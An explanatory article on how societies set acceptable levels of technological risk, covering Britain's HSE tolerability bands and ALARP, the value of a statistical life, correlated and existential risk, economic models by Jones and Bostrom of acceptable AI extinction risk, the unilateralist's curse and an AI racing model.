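# Why societies struggle to agree on how much risk to accept from new technologies

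## What "acceptable risk" means for a person, a country and the world

Acceptable risk is the amount of danger that a person or a public body is willing to take on, given the benefits and the alternatives. The question of where to set it arises with every useful technology that can also kill, such as dams, chemical plants, nuclear reactors, genetically modified organisms and, in recent years, the most capable AI systems. Almost everyone wants to avoid dying, but people still disagree about how much risk to accept, partly because "risk" covers several quantities that they weigh differently.

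### Acceptable, tolerable and negligible risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from Britain. In 1986 the report of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a planned nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of industrial safety, publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after public comment and a second inquiry. It defines risk as the chance of something adverse together with its consequences. A risk is acceptable if people are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". It is tolerable if they will live with it in return for a benefit, provided that someone controls it properly, keeps it under review and reduces it further where possible. It is negligible if it does not influence their behaviour.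 HSE's example is lightning, which people ignore apart from taking a few simple precautions, because each person in Britain has about a one in ten million chance of being killed by it each year.

The difference between a tolerable risk and an acceptable one matters politically. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the nuclear approach to workplace hazards in general, notes that society as a whole may tolerate a risk that some of its members would never agree to without reservation. When a government calls a risk tolerable, it is announcing a collective decision that many people may disagree with.

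The 2001 document sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and the regulator does not usually ask for more precautions against them. Risks in the middle band are tolerable, and The Open University notes in its teaching material that most of the debate is about these.

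### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a risk falls in the tolerable band, British law requires whoever creates it to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. Those responsible for the risk are excused only if they show that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

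ALARP therefore favours safety. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison justifies a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, but ALARP can require a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. The larger the initial risk, the larger the excess cost the owner has to bear. Near the top of the tolerable band, the owner may have to make considerable effort for a marginal reduction in risk, while near the bottom the owner may not have to spend anything. No formula sets how far costs must exceed benefits to count as grossly disproportionate.

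The rule does not promise zero risk either. HSE warns its staff that harm will sometimes occur where an operator has done all that the rule demands, and that only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely. For familiar hazards, inspectors seldom weigh risk against cost from scratch. Instead, they compare the operator's precautions with good practice, which HSE has worked out in discussion with employers, trade unions and others. A new technology may have no established practice to compare with. The operator must then weigh the remaining risk against the cost of reducing it from first principles. This requires a usable estimate of the risk, which a new technology is likely to lack. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, though it did not intend to change the principles of its tolerability framework.

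### The value of a statistical life

Regulators often value risks in money to make them easier to compare with costs. The value of a statistical life is the total a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's web page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. This would prevent one expected death among them, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life in that group.

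This does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a known person. In 2010 EPA proposed replacing the term because it so easily gives the impression of putting a price on a particular person's life.

The figure that analysts use is also less certain than it looks. EPA (2024), in its guidelines for economic analyses, recommends a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. That value is based on 26 estimates, ranging from $1.34 million to $30.23 million, from studies published between 1974 and 1991. Most of the estimates are based on the extra pay that workers receive in dangerous jobs. The economists Kniesner and Leeth estimated $1.34 million for the United States, $7.39 million for Australia and $17.02 million for Japan. Different national attitudes to death may explain some of this spread, but EPA cautions that wage studies of this kind may contain considerable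 measurement error and that the preferences they reflect may be out of date.

### Individual, societal and correlated risk

Individual risk is the chance, usually per year, that a hazard kills one particular person. Engineers calculate it for a hypothetical person, such as someone who lives within half a mile of a plant. They estimate how often each important failure would happen, how much gas or radioactivity would escape, where the weather would carry it, what dose would reach the person and what harm the dose would do. Then they add up the results for all the failures. The choice of person matters. HSE points out that a national average for deaths from hang-gliding is meaningless, because the relevant risk is the risk to people who hang-glide.

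Societal risk is the chance that a hazard kills many people at once. Analysts often plot it as a curve showing how frequently accidents kill N or more people. They treat it separately because the public tends to take one event with many victims more seriously than the same number of deaths one at a time. HSE attributes this partly to the other effects of a large accident, such as disruption, fear and questions about who was accountable. A hazard can therefore seem acceptable as an individual risk but not as a societal one. In 2001 HSE gave the example of a railway disaster: the average risk to any one person may be low, but the political response shows that the public finds the total risk unacceptable.

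A correlated risk strikes everyone exposed together or not at all. Whole populations can face such risks, and reactor engineers deal with a smaller version of the problem. A second, identical pump protects a plant if the first breaks down at random, but not if both pumps share a design fault. Engineers can use two different designs instead, but for complex tasks even this may bring only a modest gain. HSE cites experiments in which software designers, working independently on the same problem, sometimes made similar mistakes.

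Some arithmetic makes the difference plain. Suppose that a technology gives each of 8 billion people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it each year, a level that HSE adopted in 1992 as its benchmark for individual risk from new nuclear power stations. The expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 80,000 a year.

If the risks are independent, so that one person's death has no bearing on another's, about 80,000 people die every year. The standard deviation is roughly 283, so the toll stays within about a thousand of that figure in practically every year. If the risks are perfectly correlated, nobody dies from them in 99,999 years out of 100,000, on average, and all 8 billion people die in the remaining year. The chance of such a year in a given century is about 1 in 1,000.

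A limit on individual risk does not distinguish the two cases, since each person faces 1 in 100,000 in both, and neither does multiplying expected deaths by the value of a statistical life. A curve of societal risk does, though regulators drew up their curves with accidents at industrial sites in mind, and HSE warns that its own criteria may not be valid for very different types of risk. The correlated case is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Tolerating a risk also requires someone to keep it under review, which would not work in this case. The first year's deaths would reveal the danger in the independent case, but in the correlated case a hundred years without a death would be almost as likely as if the technology were perfectly safe.

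### Why agreement that death is bad fixes no limit

People may differ, first, about how likely the harm is. Statistics settle most of this for road traffic, but estimates for rare or novel accidents depend on judgement. In 1988 HSE calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million a year, but accepted that the true figure might approach 1 in 100,000 because it could not yet quantify human error and some other factors. These figures differ tenfold, even though they came from a single regulator and the technology had decades of operating experience.

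They may also differ about how bad the harm is. People may be more averse to one hazard than another even when both carry the same annual risk of death, say 1 in 1,000. HSE mentions a suggestion that people more readily tolerate sudden death by electricity in the home, which then killed 40 people a year in Britain, than something insidious like poisoning. Counting deaths also involves a choice. A fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens its victim's life by about 15 years and a fatal accident by about 35, so counting each as one death ignores that difference. EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether it is voluntary, catastrophic, delayed, man-made or new. Studies generally find that voluntariness and control change the value people place on safety, but they disagree on how much and even in which direction.

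The value of a benefit depends on the alternative. Nuclear electricity is worth more to someone who expects coal to replace it than to someone who expects the country to manage with less power. People who object to an activity on ethical grounds may give its benefits little weight.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on who bears it. A dam endangers the people who live near it, while people further away share the benefits. A policy can also lower the risk today but raise it for a later generation. Cost-benefit analysis does not consider who actually gains and who loses. As EPA explains, a policy passes the test if total benefits exceed total costs, because the winners could in principle compensate the losers.

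Finally, people disagree about who should decide. HSE thought that Parliament and the public, not the regulator, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. But by HSE's account, many experts believed the numbers were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp.

Better information would narrow disagreement about likelihood but do much less to resolve the other disputes, because people who accept the same numbers can still want different kinds of rule. HSE distinguishes three kinds. An equity rule gives every individual a right to a certain level of protection and, in practice, forbids any risk above a fixed ceiling, whatever the benefits. A utility rule compares the cost of each safety measure with the harm it prevents, and has no ceiling. A technology rule requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances. Given the same figures for a chemical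 plant, a regulator might close it under the equity rule, leave it alone under the utility rule and order an expensive refit under the technology rule. The British framework combines the three by setting a ceiling on risk and weighing costs below it, though another country could reasonably choose differently.

### What a person, a state and the world can do

A person can often decline a risk. Rock climbers, for example, choose to climb and can judge for themselves whether the pleasure is worth the danger. People demand that the risks others impose on them be much lower, but they have little power to refuse those risks. A family living next to a chemical works can avoid its risks only by moving.

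A state can impose a rule on everyone, including people who think it too strict or too lax. It can refuse a licence, and in Britain employers must meet basic safety requirements even if doing so puts them out of business. Rules can differ between countries because, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) acknowledges, one society may tolerate what another finds unacceptable, and a society may tolerate different things in war and in peace.

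A state has no authority beyond its border, but accidents abroad can still harm its people. When HSE discussed the risk from reactors then operating in Britain, it could not include the French ones, although an accident at some of them could in principle affect southern Britain. HSE described this danger as one that "exists and is accepted", though British regulators had no power to refuse the French reactors a licence.

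HSE concluded in 2001 that only international action would have any effect on some newer risks, such as those from releasing genetically modified organisms. European Union directives take precedence over the national law of member states, and treaties bind the countries that join them. But no world body can set binding limits for all technologies, as a parliament can within its own territory. This is a serious gap when a technology could harm all 8 billion people at once, because strict limits in most countries protect nobody if one country stays out and runs the technology without a limit.

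Several kinds of evidence help explain why limits on acceptable risk differ between a person, a country and the world, and when they converge. Economists and game theorists use models to calculate, from stated assumptions, how much risk is worth taking and how groups would choose. Moral arguments address when anyone may impose a risk on someone else. In laboratory experiments, volunteers face a shared danger with small stakes, and in surveys, people report what risks they would accept. National regulations and historical cases, including successful agreements, show what governments and scientists did when the danger was real. The newest and least settled evidence is the record up to late 2026 of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

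## Economic models of how much risk is worth taking

Economists can calculate how much risk is acceptable. They estimate what a technology would add to people's lives and how likely it is to end them, then work out the risk at which the expected loss equals the expected gain. For advanced AI, such calculations have produced limits from zero to more than 90%, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions that reasonable people could dispute.

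### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones considers a society that can choose how long to use an AI technology. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To simplify, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, so T measures how much society uses the technology rather than how much time passes.

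A planner who wants the highest expected well-being for everyone will keep going as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. The left side is the expected loss from one more year of use and the right side is the extra growth. The size of the population cancels out, and so does the discount rate, which is the rate at which the planner gives less weight to later years. Both scale the loss and the gain equally.

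Jones calculates v from the value of a statistical life. If the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth about $250,000. Dividing that by consumption per person, around $40,000 a year, gives a v of about 6. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose and an extra dollar does less for them. Society should therefore use the technology until v reaches g/δ, and then stop.

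How quickly v climbs depends on how well-being grows with wealth. Under log utility, a common assumption in economics, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, whether the person starts poor or rich. In that case v rises by g with each year of use. The stopping point is where v + gT = g/δ, which gives

T = 1/δ − v/g.

With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, T, the best number of years to use the technology, is 100 − 60 = 40. Over that time consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With a risk of 2% a year, T is 50 − 60, which is negative, so society should never start. The cutoff is a risk of g/v, or about 1.7% a year. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", and AI researchers disagree too widely about the danger for their views to settle which is closer to the truth.

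Oddly, the formula also implies that the planner accepts more total risk when the technology is safer each year, because the planner uses it for longer to gain more wealth. If the annual risk falls to 0.5%, T rises to 140 years and the total risk to about 50%. As the annual risk approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63%. After those 140 years, people would consume about 1.2 million times as much as today, and under log utility the last doubling is worth as much as the first.

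### How much good extra wealth does

The risk aversion coefficient, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Log utility corresponds to γ = 1. When γ is above 1, well-being cannot rise past a fixed limit, however rich people become.

When γ = 2, Jones's assumptions imply that a person's well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's American average and death counts as zero. An average American is now at 6, and infinite wealth would raise that by only one sixth, to 7, so few gambles with one's life are worth taking for more wealth. With a risk of 1% a year, society should stop after 4.5 years instead of 40. It would then be 57% richer and have run a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%.

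People who agree on every fact about the technology can still want different limits on its risk if they differ in wealth. Jones notes that the poor would be more willing than the rich to gamble for higher living standards. Under his formula with γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to start using the technology at any risk up to 4% a year, while the limit for someone who consumes twice the average is about 0.8%. A poor country and a rich one could disagree for the same reason.

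### What changes if AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the annual danger with a one-time risk. Society either adopts AI, which kills everyone at once with some probability, or does without it and grows at 2% a year. He calculates the highest risk at which adoption is worthwhile. AI raises growth to 10% a year in some versions and immediately brings unlimited consumption, which economists call a singularity, in others. He also varies whether AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

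| Risk aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, the acceptable level of risk barely changes when the payoff goes from fast growth to unlimited wealth. If γ is 1 or lower, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for unlimited wealth. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1.

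When γ is 2 or 3, the prospect of longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than the prospect of greater wealth. The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years, and a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of extinction because people care about the sum of the two risks. In this model, someone who expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease can therefore accept about a one in four chance of extinction, while an equally cautious person who expects only economic growth should refuse a one in twenty chance.

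### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and estimates how much it is worth paying to make it less dangerous. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger will reach a critical point in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

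Jones uses Covid-19 to show that such sums have a precedent. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the pandemic, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that the analogy is loose, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

Jones's full model starts from a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly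 where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones calculated all of these results without placing any value on future generations.

These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million figure. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs each person about $134,000, but lowering each person's risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equations in this version, dated March 2025, appear to treat a decade of lower consumption as a single year, which understates the cost of safety about tenfold. With the same dollar figures and Jones's other starting assumptions, spending would be worthwhile only above an initial risk of about 2.5%. Large spending may still be justified for someone who thinks the risk is 5% or 10%, but a 1% risk does not seem to be enough.

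### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counted years of life instead of wealth and reached much higher limits on acceptable risk than Jones. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless something changes, so Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

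His calculation takes a person-affecting view, on which a choice is judged by its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Suppose that people have L0 years left on average without superintelligence and L1 years with it, and that launching it kills everyone with probability p. A launch raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × L1 is greater than L0, or

p < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. For L1, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. The limit is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

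Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the answer depends on whether ageing can be stopped, and nobody has evidence that it can. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Even 33% is well above the limits that Jones finds for cautious people when AI brings only wealth. One reason is that the simple formula gives the thousandth year of life as much weight as the next one. Many people care less about distant years, and Bostrom allows for this in later versions with a discount rate. Applying his 3% rate to the simple choice between launching now and never launching lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%, while a 1.5% rate lowers it to about 61%. Discounting reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, but has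 much less effect on the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy.

The acceptable level of risk also depends on age. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, an old person with 5 years left would gain from a launch at any risk below 80%, but a young person with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If society also gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date for society as a whole moves earlier. He acknowledges that people's stated wishes may not follow this pattern, since a grandmother may care more about her grandchildren's safety than her own remaining years.

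### Waiting until the risk falls

A choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom's next model includes it. Each year of delay costs the lives of about 2.5% of the people now alive, but safety work also reduces the danger by a constant fraction each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

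where m0 is the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m1 is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk is already below this level, waiting is a mistake.

In this model, the level of risk at which people should launch a technology depends on how quickly the risk is falling, not on how high it was at the start. If safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year, people should launch once it falls to 69%. If it cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should wait until it falls to 19%, and at 50% a year, until it falls to 3.4%. Faster progress justifies a much stricter limit because it makes each year of waiting more valuable.

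*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates how long to delay launching a technology that might kill everyone, and the delays are often short. If safety improves by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months when the initial risk is 20%, and about nine years when it is 50%. Discounting the future can make the delay much longer when safety improves slowly. With an initial risk of 80% and improvement of 1% a year, the best delay is 14 years without discounting and 76 years at a 3% discount rate. But if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour launching sooner.

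Bostrom then assumes that people are cautious about gambling with their lifespan. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, even though it wouldn't change their life expectancy. He models this caution with a coefficient of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. The coefficient plays a similar role to Jones's γ but applies to years of healthy life instead of consumption. At this value, the optimal delays are only modestly longer.

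His more elaborate versions separate the time before the technology exists from the time after. Researchers can learn most about a system's dangers once they can test the system itself, so safety should improve fastest just after it becomes available. A pause at that point improves safety more than an equally long pause earlier, and the best length is often between a few months and a few years. Developers can also use test results to decide whether to shorten or extend the pause, provided they are willing to act on bad results. If other medical advances lowered death rates first, fewer people would die during the wait, and a longer delay could be worthwhile.

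### Objections to the 97% figure

In reply to readers' comments, Bostrom denied that the simple model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable. He said 97% is only the level above which a launch no longer raises average life expectancy. The simple model ignores who gains and who loses, and it values a year added to a long life as much as a year added to a short one. Bostrom also warns in the paper that even its more complicated models do not support any particular policy. Readers understandably took the number as a recommendation, though, since it appears in a table titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

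One critic pointed out that Bostrom's model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, chosen at random, so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's footnote allows the probability to stand for the expected fraction of the population killed. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous, yet it is better than the first in one respect, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. Those are reasons to reject the lottery, but they do not make extinction any better. Jones acknowledges that his model has the same limitation, since it treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. He expects people who object to this to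 want stricter limits.

In his response, *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects to Bostrom's whole approach. In his view, Bostrom replaces what people want with what would be good for them. Häggström doubts that an ordinary person, offered the prospect of living to 1,000, would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030. Many people want their children to outlive them or humanity to continue, and a sum of expected life years does not include those wishes. He also criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent, which is a moral question in its own right. He thinks Bostrom's disclaimers let him distance himself from conclusions that policymakers may still take literally.

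In response to similar complaints, Bostrom said he does not consider the person-affecting view correct on its own. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible moral outlook, and that it is useful to work out its consequences separately. He added that governments do far more for their current citizens than for people who might live thousands of years from now. His critics responded that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

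A small amount of concern for future generations is enough to change the result. One reader suggested letting people give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. Suppose a technology starts with a 50% risk of extinction, and safety work cuts that risk by 5% a year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is in about 9 years, when the risk is still 32%. With the 10% sacrifice, people could wait about 22 years, until the risk is 16%. That would halve the chance of extinction and still leave them a life expectancy of nearly 700 years, if the model's optimistic assumptions about medicine are right.

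Other readers thought Bostrom had left out important possibilities. He assigns no probability to a breakthrough in longevity research without superintelligence, though he agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a longer wait. He also treats death as the worst outcome, but some readers feared that a few people could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever.

### Counting future generations

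On an impersonal view, people who would never be born also count. Bostrom himself took this view in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). In a passage that Häggström quotes, he estimated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. This implies at least 10 million billion lives are at stake.

The two views differ on how much a year's delay to superintelligence must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year. Suppose that superintelligence would have saved them all. On Bostrom's 2013 figures, lowering the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point would still justify the delay. In his 2026 model, when the risk is 20%, the delay has to lower it by about 2 percentage points. The expected medical benefits are the same in both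 cases, and almost all of the difference, a factor of about three million, comes from whether future people count.

Giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. Jones tested this in his model of a single gamble by reducing the discount rate. With unlimited wealth, γ = 2 and no effect on mortality, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer.

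The second result depends on the assumption that society must adopt AI now or never. If society could adopt AI later, once it was safer, later generations could still have long lives and the present generation would not need to accept a 91% chance of extinction for their sake. Jones acknowledges that waiting for the risk to fall might be best, but his model does not include that option. People who care equally about the distant future may therefore disagree completely about AI if some of them think that refusing it now means losing it for good.

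### What calculation can and cannot settle

Two people can use a model to find the source of a disagreement that might otherwise look like a clash between recklessness and timidity. If one would accept a 35% risk of extinction for 10% growth and the other would accept only a 2% risk, they may agree about AI but differ over how much good extra wealth does. They can test this by changing only γ. If their limits are instead 97% and 33%, they may disagree about how far medicine could extend life.

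Evidence could resolve some of these disputes. Safety researchers may learn how fast their work is reducing the danger, and doctors may find out whether ageing can be slowed. Others are harder to resolve because nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in living standards or a life of 1,400 years, and studies of much smaller gambles may be a poor guide. Whether to count people who do not yet exist is a moral question that measurement cannot settle.

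The models also assume that someone controls the technology. Jones imagines a planner who can stop it at will, and Bostrom calculates the best date as if the world could choose it. Bostrom accepts that in reality nobody fully controls the timing and that people want different dates. Trying to enforce a pause could drive the work underground or into less cooperative countries, which might leave the world in more danger.

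## Models of collective decisions about risk

When no single planner controls a technology, several companies or countries may each decide whether to build it. Such a group can end up taking a risk that few of its members want. One member may misjudge the danger and build it alone, or rivals may cut back on safety to get ahead of each other. Even a group that decides together may find no consistent way to combine its members' beliefs and values.

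### The unilateralist's curse

Imagine five laboratories that could each release a new technology, and suppose that releasing it would do more harm than good. Every laboratory cares only about the common good, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%.

With 20 laboratories the chance is 88%, even though no laboratory has become more careless.

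Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent has a 16% chance of acting wrongly, and the chance that at least one of five agents does so is 58%. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which tends to move further away.

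The agents in this model are neither selfish nor biased, but their errors must be at least partly independent. If all five laboratories relied on the same flawed test, they would be wrong together, and the chance of a release would be 10% instead of 41%.

Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Australia's wild rabbits. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The same problem arose when a small team synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus.

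The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action. Suppose five countries must all ratify a treaty limiting a dangerous technology, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the treaty harmful. The chance that the treaty fails is again 41%. International decisions can suffer from both problems, since any capable country can release a technology and any country with a veto can block a limit on it.

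### Deferring to the group

To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People who could act alone for the common good should become reluctant enough to do so that the group's bias towards action is cancelled. They could pool their evidence, lower their own estimates of the value of acting, or let the group decide even if they still disagree with it.

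In the five-laboratory example, letting one laboratory decide for all five would cut the chance of a harmful release from 41% to 10%. A majority vote would cut it to 0.9%, because at least three laboratories would have to make the same mistake. If the laboratories cannot communicate, each could imagine how a vote would go and follow the result. National laws can also stop people acting alone, but the same problem may then arise between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the technology will permit it.

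A vote raises the question of who should take part. Limiting it to those able to release the technology excludes anyone who chose not to develop it because it seemed too dangerous, which tilts the result towards release. It also excludes most of the people who would bear the risk. But a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to a vote, since it would influence the others without giving up anything itself.

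### Whether acting alone has done more good than harm

Conformity would have prevented some lone acts that many people now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing".

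The essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives further examples, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. It also argues that people who want to stop something should point to a specific harm instead.

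Bostrom and colleagues reply that lone successes may be easier to remember than lone failures. They also accept that the curse may have done some good by offsetting excessive deference to authority, in which case removing it would help only where people no longer defer too much. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky, because many separate decisions to defy authority amounted to one large bet on science, which paid off. One reader of the essay argued that Galileo and the Church disagreed about values as well as facts. The curse concerns people who have the same goals but judge an action's value differently, so Galileo's case is not a clear test of it.

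History is a reasonable guide to inventions whose harms people could survive and correct, but a poor guide to existential risk, because nobody would have survived to record a single act that killed everyone.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often keep the curse under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch those side effects. Similarly, a market benefits from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people expect to fail. Armstrong believes the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where no later stage can reliably catch a mistake. He puts future AI in all three groups.

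### Reasoning about other people's silence

A laboratory can also allow for the curse without talking to the others. Its decision matters only if no other laboratory releases the technology, so it should consider what that would imply about their test results. Suppose that the technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and that each of five laboratories runs a test that is right 90% of the time. A laboratory with a favourable result would normally be 90% confident that the technology is good. But if the other four always follow their own tests and none of them releases it, they must all have had unfavourable results. Four unfavourable results against one favourable result leave only about a 1 in 730 chance that the technology is good, so the laboratory should hold back.

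If every laboratory reasons this way, however, none releases the technology whatever its test shows, so a laboratory can learn nothing from the others' inaction. Each then has reason to trust its own test again. In one stable solution, a laboratory with a favourable test releases the technology only some of the time. If a harmful release and a missed opportunity are equally bad, the right frequency in this example is about half the time. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer used the same logic in 1998 to study jurors, whose votes under a unanimity rule matter only if everyone else votes to convict.

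| How the five laboratories decide | Chance of releasing a bad technology | Chance of missing a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own test | 41% | 0.001% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 23% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |

As the number of laboratories grows, the chance of a harmful release approaches 100% if each relies only on its own test. If each also considers what the others' decision not to release suggests about the danger, the chance never rises above about 24%. The curse is therefore extreme only when laboratories ignore this evidence. Considering it still reduces the risk much less than a vote does.

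The correction is also difficult to make. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the necessary calculations in real cases, where they may not know how many others could act or how reliable their judgements are. People often fail to make the equivalent correction when they bid. In an experiment discussed in *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), the average bid was 3.78, compared with the prediction of about 3 for fully rational bidders.

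### Racing at the expense of safety

Laboratories in a race may judge the danger correctly and still accept too much of it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

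A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The team has no reason to change its level of safety when the gain equals the loss:

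s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n).

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses full safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It is also lower when μ is small, because skimping on safety then affects who wins more than skill does.

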